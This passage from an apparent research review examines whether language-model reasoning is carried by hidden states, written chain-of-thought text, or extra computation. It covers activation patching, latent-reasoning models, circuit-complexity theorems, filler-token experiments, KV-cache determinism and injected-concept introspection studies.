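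In later experiments, Anthropic found the same pattern in a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

It remains unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for planning in three families of models, using probes to find the coming rhyme and activation patching to see whether the model used it. Larger models increasingly encoded the rhyme at the line break. But when writing the second line, every size of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3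 up to 70 billion continued to rely on the last word of the first line, and did not use the rhyme encoded at the line break.

### Copying hidden states out of a worked solution

Recall and rhyme involve only a few unwritten steps. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, examined longer solutions to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. They ran each problem twice, once telling the model to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the final number. They saved the hidden state of every reasoning token at every layer. Then they repeated the direct-answer run, replaced the hidden state at the last prompt position with a saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue. They did this for each reasoning token at every second layer and at the final layer.

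| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The patches also produced correct answers to some problems that the written reasoning had gotten wrong. In one, Imma feeds her 3 cats twice a day with 60 grams of food, and the task is to work out how long 720 grams will last. Llama's reasoning left out the number of cats and arrived at 6 days. When the researchers copied in the hidden state from the word "need", near the start of that reasoning, the model included all three cats and answered 2. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that single hidden states often contain enough information to solve the problem.

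The last row counts a problem as solved if any one of its patches works, so its figures are less impressive than they look. Llama has 32 layers, so a reasoning text of 150 tokens yields about 2,400 patches. If each patch had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of producing the right number by luck, about 99 per cent of problems would still count as solved. The 99.5 per cent figure therefore can't be compared with the 84.6 per cent that the model achieved in one attempt.

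Luck explains only part of the effect. The average success rate of individual patches in Llama was 19.6 per cent in early layers and about 30 per cent in middle and late ones, compared with 8.7 per cent for direct answers. The researchers also took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each copied state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7 per cent still gave the right answer. This means about a fifth of the successes would have occurred with almost any change at that position, while the rest depended on what the copied state contained.

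The patched state may have contained little more than a signal to start working through the problem. The question stays in the context after the patch, so a state that overrides the instruction not to show steps could let the model solve the problem by writing them out as usual. A random vector carries no such signal, so the control can't rule this out.

The outputs give some support for this. When a patch led Llama to write a full solution, the answer was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent when the model wrote only a final answer, which is barely more than without a patch. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about four in five successes included written steps or equations. States from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked more often (33.6 per cent) than states from the last quarter (22.0 per cent), even though most of the solution has been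 written by the last quarter. When the model had enough room to write, patching from one fixed layer and relative position in that first quarter solved 80 per cent of the problems, close to the model's normal accuracy with reasoning. States taken from verbs worked about three times as often as states taken from the numbers in a calculation.

Other work suggests that such a switch exists. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering specific features can trigger reasoning without a step-by-step prompt. Copying states from reasoning about a different problem would distinguish the two explanations. If those patches worked equally well, the copied states would be supplying a way of answering rather than a solution.

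Some hidden states probably contain an answer. For 92.7 per cent of problems, at least one patch made Llama give the right number without written steps, and answers given this way were more often right when the state came from the last quarter of the reasoning. But the 92.7 per cent figure again allows many attempts, and by the last quarter the reasoning text has often stated the answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues have good evidence that one hidden state can set off successful reasoning, but much weaker evidence that it contains the result.

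### Models that reason in vectors

Some researchers train models to reason without intermediate text. Instead of turning the last hidden state into a token between forward passes, Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds it straight back in. CODI (2025) first passes it through a small trained network:

```
ordinary:  hidden state → token → vector → next pass
Coconut:   hidden state → next pass
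CODI:      hidden state → small network → next pass
```

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces the written steps with vectors, one at a time, until no written steps remain. CODI trains the model to match, at chosen points, the hidden states of a version that writes out its reasoning. Once trained, the model starts its silent reasoning at a special token and processes a fixed number of vectors before it answers, according to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026).

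During these steps the second premise of State over Tokens is false, because the model passes vectors rather than tokens from one call to the next. Coconut does better than written reasoning on tasks where backtracking helps, and Wang cites this as evidence that hidden-state reasoning is a working mechanism. He rates the evidence as medium-strength because each vector also gives the model another round of computation.

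Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether the vectors affect the answer. They used both kinds of model in three sizes, from GPT-2 to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, each with six silent steps. They set one step's vector to zero, let the later steps run, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10 to 20 per cent or more of their answers, and zeroing a middle step often had the largest effect. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10 per cent. Stronger models changed their answers less often.

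In most settings, then, replacing any single step with zeros left the large majority of answers unchanged. That step may have contributed nothing, or the other five may have held the same information. The answers that did change are also hard to interpret, because the model does not normally receive a vector of zeros, and one might disrupt it whatever the original vector contained.

Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected the model's prediction of the correct answer at each later step. In models that wrote their reasoning, the strongest influence was usually on the next step. In Coconut and CODI it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently ran from an early step directly to the last. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a silent step is a single vector, whereas the researchers represented a written step by the hidden state of its last token, so changing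 that state left the step's other tokens in place.

In a third experiment, Li and colleagues took yes-or-no questions on which a model's answer varied, and scored each step by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities. A high score means that neither answer dominates. One answer dominated from early on when they read the probabilities with a fixed answer template, but both kept substantial probability until the last step when they used a separate probing prompt. Whether the vectors hold several possibilities at once therefore depends partly on how one reads them.

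Other studies give this view less support. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) concludes that Coconut's vectors act mostly as placeholders and that some of its gains come from using superficial patterns in the data. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* found evidence against the claim that these models search many paths at once on certain logic tasks. The evidence from CODI is more favourable to the view. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites work in which CODI's vectors held the intermediate facts of multi-step questions, or alternated between storing and computing, although the model fell back on shortcuts on longer chains.

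Even the favourable results show only what models can do after special training. An ordinary chat model has to turn each hidden state into a token before the next pass, and it may divide the reasoning between hidden states and text quite differently.

### Whether hidden states and text are rivals

The main objection to H1 is that an ordinary model can recompute every hidden state from the tokens, including the one that holds the planned "rabbit", and that the text affects the answer only through those states. If so, "latent" and "textual" describe the same process at two levels, and H1 and H2 are not competing explanations.

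Defenders of H1 can reply that different computations can produce the same text. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "95" when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found that one set of features estimated a sum near 92 while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5, and the model combined the two results. Asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. A network that did carry the 1 could have written the same words. The answer "Austin" is similarly ambiguous, since a model could produce it from a memorised link or by first identifying Texas. The difference matters in practice because a model that relies on memorised links will fail on a pair of facts it has never seen together.

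The reply shows that text is a poor guide to the computation, but not that hidden states add information of their own. With fixed weights and a fixed context, the network performs only one computation, up to rounding. Other computations seem possible only to an observer who sees the words and doesn't know which computation the weights carry out. Written steps can help produce an answer if they come before it, but the explanation of 36 + 59 came afterward, so it could not have helped.

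The remaining disagreement is about which interventions change the answer most. Wang's comparison on GSM8K-Platinum tests this directly, but only by combining preserved hidden states with corrupted text, a mismatch that never arises when a model runs normally. In normal use, hidden states and written text can complement each other. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two unwritten steps for every written one could, in principle, reason twice as deep with the same length of text.

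## The view that extra computation matters more than what is written

A model that writes 300 words before it answers runs several hundred more forward passes than one that answers immediately. The third view, Wang's H0, is that this extra computation produces most of the gain, whatever form it takes. The best argument for this view is mathematical and concerns what a network with a fixed number of layers can compute.

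### A long list of moves

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A model receives a list of moves and has to give the final order. If it writes down the order after every move, its work looks like this:

```
start                      A B C D E
swap 1st and 2nd           B A C D E
swap 2nd and 5th           B E C D A
move the 1st to the end    E C D A B
swap 1st and 3rd           D C E A B
```

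Each line depends only on the line above and the next move, so the thousandth line is no harder to work out than the fourth.

A model that has to answer at once must work out the final order in one pass through its L layers, which allows at most L stages of computation, however long the list of moves is. Following 1,000 moves one at a time would take 1,000 stages. The network can use fewer by working in parallel. Any two consecutive moves amount to a single rearrangement, so it can combine moves 1 and 2 while it combines moves 3 and 4, and then combine the results. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 moves and twenty for a million. Because the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list would still need more rounds than this method can fit in one pass.

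Some lists allow a better shortcut. For example, if every move swaps the same two cups, the result depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a network can count them all at once. Counting is not enough for arbitrary moves on five cups, because the order of the moves matters. The first two moves above give B E C D A, but in reverse order they give E A C D B. Five is the smallest number of objects for which nobody knows a fixed-depth method that works on lists of any length without an enormous number of components.

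### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists describe such limits with families of circuits, one circuit for each input length n. In the three classes relevant here, the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

| Class | Depth | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible |
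| NC¹ | Proportional to log n | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs |

Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations (rearrangements) of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could do it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

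Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing adds. Let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide by writing t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of n tokens. For transformers that store each number with a precision of order log(n + t(n)) bits, they proved

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

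CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²), up to logarithmic factors

TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve with that order of steps and memory, respectively. The proof of the first inclusion uses a transformer in which every written token records one step of the machine, and attention reconstructs the machine's memory from these records. The construction holds for up to polynomially many steps. It requires an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual normalisation.

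The consequences depend on how many tokens the model writes. In the table, L is the class of problems solvable with memory of order log n, NL is the class solvable with the same amount of memory by machines that may guess, and P is the class solvable in polynomial time.

| Tokens written | What transformers can solve | What follows, and on what assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | They cannot compose long lists of permutations if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
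| Order log n | Only problems in L | They cannot decide whether a directed graph connects two nodes if L ≠ NL |
| Order n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups | Writing adds power if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Writing adds power if TC⁰ ≠ P |

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) obtains a tighter limit by assuming that the transformer uses a fixed number of bits per number and rounds after every addition, as real hardware does. Such a transformer, with a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in AC⁰, even if it writes on the order of log n tokens. Writing that few tokens doesn't let it solve problems outside AC⁰ because the number of possible texts grows only as a power of n, and a circuit can check them all at the same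 time.

Longer texts do add something. For any polynomial T, they proved

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

SIZE[T(n)] is the set of problems solvable by circuits with order T(n) gates. The three entries on the right give the order of the number of written tokens, the length of the hidden-state vectors and the bits per number. In the construction, each token is the output of one gate. Attention retrieves the gate's two inputs, and the MLP computes the output, which the next pass can use.

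Their theorem on permutations concerns whether applying n permutations of five objects in sequence restores the original order. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer with constant precision can decide this by writing on the order of n tokens before answering, but a transformer that writes none cannot, even with vectors whose length is polynomial in n and on the order of log n bits per number.

These assumptions remain unproved, although AI systems settled many other long-standing questions in the autumn of 2026. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists OpenAI's October results, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. That proof does not separate L from NL or P, and Fortnow says none of the results bring a solution to P versus NP any closer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains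 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this result is about circuits that add and multiply numbers. It does not separate TC⁰ from NC¹, which are both classes of circuits that work with true and false values.

Writing intermediate tokens adds power to constant-precision transformers, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. Without those tokens, such transformers can compute only what AC⁰ circuits can, and AC⁰ circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. A constant-precision transformer can do so if it writes on the order of n tokens for a string of length n.

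These theorems concern what some choice of weights can do as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish how long a list a particular model can handle in one pass, or whether training will find the right weights.

### Permutations in trained transformers

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20 per cent, about what guessing from 1 to 5 would achieve. Some models received the intermediate results as training targets but could not read them back as input, and they failed too. Only models with the earlier results in their input did well, so using those results as training targets was not enough.

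In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) had models combine lists of permutations of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. The models wrote the running result after each permutation and were always right, on lists of up to 128. When the researchers replaced this text with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the same as the 1.7 per cent expected from guessing. They also trained models to produce the running result at every position without feeding it back as input. Two-layer models kept track for about 8 permutations, four-layer models for about 30 and eight-layer models for about 110.

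Other results in the same paper fit the theory less well than He and colleagues suggest. Models that wrote the running result only at intervals did no better than chance. The depth limit can't explain this when the intervals are short, because a four-layer model can handle about 30 permutations in one pass. Training probably failed to find a solution that exists. On another family of permutations, which a fixed-depth circuit can compose perfectly, models without written steps reached only 25 per cent accuracy. Low accuracy without reasoning text therefore doesn't show that a task needs serial steps.

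The same problem affects their test of whether Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters could follow rotations of an object. Without reasoning text, every model scored at most 3 per cent, even on lists of four rotations. Combining the rotations in pairs would solve a list of four in two rounds, and these models have dozens of layers. The models did just as badly on the families that need no serial steps.

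### Serial steps and parallel width

Extra tokens can add computation in two ways. They can add serial steps, each using the result of the step before, as the lines of the cup example do. They can also add parallel width, which means more positions computing side by side, with no results passed through the tokens between them.

```
written steps:  pass ─► token ─► pass ─► token ─► pass ─► answer
filler:         question + . . . . . . ─► one set of layers ─► answer
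```

Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, lets a model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence. The dots are known in advance, so inference software can process them all at once. Each dot adds a hidden state at every layer, which may hold a fact or partial result that would not fit elsewhere. But any path from the question to the answer still passes through at most L layers. This is true even if the model generates the dots one at a time, because a dot that is the same for every question cannot carry a result back to the first layer.

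He and colleagues prove this as a theorem. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. Replacing a model's reasoning with text that a fixed-depth procedure produced without reading that reasoning limits the model's accuracy to this ceiling, however the model was trained. For the 60 permutations, the ceiling approaches chance on long lists, assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The theorem also covers models that reason in a fixed number of vectors, such as Coconut and CODI when tested with six silent steps.

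Repeating the question also adds only width, but it may help in another way, by letting every word in the second copy attend to the whole first copy. When the question appears only once, its first words cannot attend to its last words.

### Filler tokens in large models

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that filler could match written reasoning on certain tasks whose parts a model can work on in parallel. The small transformers in the study needed special training to use the filler, and commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from it. Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea, a special pause token. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), the token helped on several benchmarks when models saw it from the start of training, but results were mixed when developers introduced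 it later.

More recent models can benefit from extra tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer maths problems immediately. He either added a count such as "1 2 3" after the problem or repeated the problem several times. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2 per cent to 51.0 per cent with a count to 300, and to 51.2 per cent with five copies of the problem. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude Opus 3.

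Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with a count to 100. Brauer and colleagues tested open models on questions with a known intermediate result. The table gives selected accuracies from all three studies.

| Study | Model | Task | No filler | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | 46.8% | 58.7% |
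| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | 53.2% | 31.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Four-digit multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Recall a number and add to it | 54% | 72% |
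| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |

The gains vary widely, and repeating the problem is more reliable than adding filler. Ten copies of the problem raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score to 68.3 per cent, while filler lowered it. Ten copies also raised GPT-5.2's score from 25.0 to 33.3 per cent, while filler made no clear difference. The largest reported gain from filler, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is uncertain because the model's interface did not let the researchers insert the filler into the reply themselves, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that selection effects may have influenced the result. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve because it scored 99.8 per cent on arithmetic without filler.

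Brauer and colleagues studied what the models computed at the filler positions by converting hidden states into word scores with each model's own output matrix, a method known as the logit lens. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared, but the sum was missing.

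To test whether the model used these states, they took two questions that differed only in the recalled fact and copied the cached keys and values at the filler positions from the first into the second. With 100 dots as filler, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases.

The equations are the clearest evidence that filler adds width, meaning more positions where the model can compute. Each equation required a short chain of dependent steps. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, in order from earlier to later layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same layer order but across many positions. When the model wrote its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler can therefore help with dependent steps, as long as the chain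 is short enough to fit within the layers.

Filler can improve answers even when the model cannot use it for computation about the question. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything earlier, so their hidden states could contain nothing about the problem. The filler still improved performance on multiplication without worked examples. It may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or shifted the answer to a more favourable position. However, Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question, which also cannot contain anything about the problem, did not help on their tasks. The mechanism therefore seems to depend on the task and the model.

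### Training on traces without meaning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2026) examined whether the meaning of reasoning text matters when a model learns to produce it. They trained some transformers from scratch on problems paired with a formal solver's solutions and traces, which are records of its intermediate steps. The steps follow formal rules, so a program can check whether each one is valid. They trained other models on corrupted traces unrelated to the problems they accompanied.

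Models trained on correct traces and models trained on corrupted traces produced correct solutions at largely similar rates, and the models trained on corrupted traces did better on problems unlike those in training. Models trained on correct traces clearly beat models trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes wrote invalid traces before correct solutions. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. The length of a trace was also only weakly related to how much computation the problem required.

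These results are strong evidence against the idea that a trace helps only if its steps are valid, but weaker evidence that extra serial computation produced the gain. A model that learns to write traces unrelated to the problem is in effect writing filler, which adds no serial steps. If it still solves the problem, its layers are probably enough for problems of that size. The traces may also have helped during training in ways unrelated to the computation the model does when it answers. On long lists of permutations, where fixed depth is not enough, an unrelated trace could not replace the running result.

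A transformer trained on a single task with meaningless traces is also a poor guide to ordinary models, because its training doesn't teach it to use the content of the trace. Ordinary models learn from human writing in which the steps usually bear on the problem, and developers then reward them for correct answers reached through written steps. Pfau and colleagues' small transformers have the same limitation, because they were trained to use filler. Such experiments show what a transformer can learn to do. Baherwani and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning on examples nor reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B a benefit from filler that lasted into testing, which suggests that even teaching a model to use filler is not easy.

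### How much "more computation" explains

The gains from filler support the claim that models can use more parallel computation. Wang describes these gains as exactly the kind of result H0 predicts, but he defines H0 in terms of serial computation, which filler does not add.

In an ordinary transformer, another token adds a usable serial step only if it depends on what earlier passes computed. H0 is therefore wrong about long lists of permutations if it means that any tokens would work. It remains plausible if it means that the computed result can take any form the network can use, such as English, a private code or a vector. For written text, this second reading is close to the view in State over Tokens.

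The theory does account for where written reasoning helps most. *Opening the Black Box* cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, where later steps often depend on earlier ones. Gains elsewhere were much smaller, and performance sometimes fell.

The filler results, however, support Wang's warning that H0 can be used to explain almost any result. If filler improves a score, the explanation is that the model had more computation. If filler lowers the score, as with Gemini 3 Pro, the explanation is that the model used the computation badly, and if copies of the question work better than filler, it is that they helped the model use it well. A testable version would have to define equal amounts of computation in advance and predict roughly equal gains from them.

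The filler experiments come close to testing this view, and their results contradict its prediction. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B 17 kinds of filler of about the same length. Some raised accuracy on multiplication and others lowered it. The kinds that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped the most when it had five or ten.

Filler also provides only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, reasoning in text raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 90.6 per cent, and a count to 300 gave about an eighth of that improvement. The comparison favours text, because the model had up to 12,000 tokens for its reasoning.

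## Whether anything beyond the text carries over from one token to the next

State over Tokens and the theorems about written steps both assume that an ordinary model passes only tokens from one forward pass to the next. The KV cache is the obvious possible exception, since it stores numbers that earlier passes computed, but two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether using it changes the output. Qasim and colleagues got the same output with and without the cache. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared 31,500 pairs of runs with and without it and found different output in every pair.

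### The same algebra with different rounding

Qasim and colleagues start from how a layer computes the key k and the value v for the token at position p. If h is the hidden state that enters the layer,

k = R(p) · Wₖ · norm(h)

v = Wᵥ · norm(h)

Training fixes the matrices Wₖ and Wᵥ, norm is a rescaling, and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position. Anyone who has the hidden states can therefore rebuild the cache, and the tokens determine the hidden states. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the rebuilt keys and values matched the stored ones to the last bit wherever attention covered the whole context. With greedy decoding, each model also produced the same 30 tokens whether it used the cache or re-ran the whole sequence for every token.

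The formula for keys fails in 29 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, where attention covers only a recent window of tokens. Those layers count positions from the start of the window, so rebuilding their keys also requires knowing where the window begins. Without that adjustment, Gemma's accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2 to 25.0 per cent, about chance. The text also determines that starting position, and Gemma still generated the same 30 tokens when the researchers re-ran the whole sequence normally.

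The proof that runs with and without a cache produce exactly the same numbers holds only if both perform the same operations in the same order, because computers round after each operation. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, while adding 1 and 1 first gives 2,050. With 32 bits, both orders give 2,050. A run with a cache processes one new token at a time and a run without one processes the whole sequence together, so the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

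Chodavarapu and Xu tested this explanation on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 600 school maths problems for each. In 16-bit arithmetic, removing the cache changed the chosen token at about 1.1 per cent of steps. In 32-bit arithmetic it never did, and the average difference between the probabilities with and without the cache was almost zero. Rounding is most likely to change the chosen token when two candidates are nearly tied. After one token changes, the rest of the text can also change.

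Qasim and colleagues also used a 16-bit format, so precision alone doesn't explain why the papers disagree. The length of the runs explains part of it. If 1.1 per cent of steps change the token, about 70 per cent of 30-token runs would still match, and six runs in a row would all match about one time in eight. About a quarter of 128-token runs would also match, yet none of Chodavarapu and Xu's 31,500 pairs did, even though their runs were at most 128 tokens long. Most pairs split at the first generated token, so the later comparisons were between different texts. Rounding that changes about one token in 90 should not split most pairs that early. Some other difference between the two set-ups probably contributed, and the comparison of 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic is the better evidence.

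Chodavarapu and Xu also conclude that the discrepancy is in the cache, not the hidden states, because copying hidden states from the cached run into the uncached one did not remove it. But they copied states at only one step, which left the keys and values from other positions unchanged. When Qasim and colleagues replaced all the hidden states at a layer with those from another question, the output matched the new states exactly. When asked what language people speak in France, a small model output "Canberra" because the copied states came from a question about the capital of Australia. The cache can preserve rounding errors from earlier steps, but Chodavarapu and Xu's result doesn't show that it holds anything else.

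The text therefore determines the output only if the order of the arithmetic also stays the same. Chodavarapu and Xu describe work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that 16-bit rounding makes outputs vary with the hardware, the number of processors and the batch size (how many requests a server handles together). Even under greedy decoding, the same chat can get a different reply because other people are using the service. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag's *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), providers also reuse stored keys and values between requests, but only if the new request begins with exactly the same tokens and reaches the same machine. A user can't tell whether the server reused the stored keys and values or computed them again.

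Rounding error carries over from one token to the next along with the text. It can change which token is chosen when the top candidates are nearly tied, but neither paper gives any reason to think that it stores information about the conversation.

### A word put in the model's mouth

A cache that adds no information beyond the text can still matter to how the model works. If a user asks a model whether it meant to say a certain word, the model could work out afresh, from the text alone, how likely it was to say that word. Alternatively, attention could retrieve what earlier positions had computed about the upcoming reply. Both processes would lead to much the same answer in a normal run, so an experiment is needed to determine which one the model used.

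Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Claude models by writing a reply in the model's place, which researchers call prefilling. The prompt gave a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked in the next user message whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

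In other runs, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence, before the reply. Lindsey computed the vector by recording the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to call the word an accident, and it made up reasons why "bread" had come to mind. Over 50 pairs of sentences and words, this drop was significant when Lindsey injected the vector slightly past the middle layer. Injecting the same vector after the reply, at the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drops, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

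The context contained the same words with and without the injection, so the model must have used hidden states from before the reply, not just the words, to judge the reply. But those states weren't necessarily a record of what it intended to say. The injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a sensible reply. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but it could do that while still treating the sentence as related to bread.

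In a second experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection before naming the concept, and named it correctly, in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. But the injection continued while the model wrote its answer, so the model could have been reacting to the ongoing injection rather than to an earlier state.

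### Injections that end before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled this out with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model. They added the vector only while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply. Then they removed the vector, kept the cached keys and values, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

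| First message | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the experiment | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Also includes a document arguing that models can detect injections | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document explained how attention gives a model access to earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The injection was the same with and without the document, so the document caused the rise from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent in the model's answers. Text that encouraged a "yes" in general would also have raised the figure without an injection, which rose by only 0.6 points.

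The cached states also carried information about which concept the researchers had injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the concept from a numbered list of nine, shuffled between trials. They read the answer from a layer near the end of the network. Under the prompt that worked best, the readout was right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but it was never right for "cats" or "bread". Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on whether the model reported an injection.

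Detection depended heavily on the wording. When the researchers asked Qwen more vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached its best accuracy, 84 per cent, with a page of meaningless filler text. The document that had helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. None of these figures is a stable measure of how well a model can read its earlier states.

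A "yes" is also hard to interpret. Injection barely changed answers to plain factual questions, but it shifted answers by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell an altered hidden state from an altered input. Two of the three models reproduced Lindsey's result, but both also often reported an injection when the researchers had manipulated only the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as chance when given a separate option for reporting a manipulated prompt. These models may have noticed something odd without being able to tell whether the hidden state or the prompt had been altered.

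Work on the mechanism partly supports that reading. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features. The first group, in the layers soon after the injection, responds to disturbances in many different directions. It suppresses the second group, in later layers, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect a disturbance without identifying the concept.

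Macar and colleagues also found that training affects whether the model reports what it detects. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. In OLMo-3.1-32B, reliable detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Before that, the model often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. The rate of "yes" answers can therefore be misleading, because a model may fail to report information it has or may be generally inclined to answer "yes".

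Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment shows that hidden states from an earlier turn can affect a later answer after the intervention has ended, even though the text of the conversation is the same. They accept that they have not shown that a model monitors its own states.

### When the text would produce the same states again

Injection breaks the normal link between text and hidden states. The cache held a concept that the text lacked only because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had put it there. If they had deleted the altered cache and let the network recompute it from the transcript, they would have reproduced their control run, in which the probability of "yes" was 0.8 per cent.

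The injection experiments therefore show that a model uses its earlier internal states when it produces later tokens. They give no evidence that those states normally contain information, such as a planned rhyme, that the model would not recompute from the text alone.

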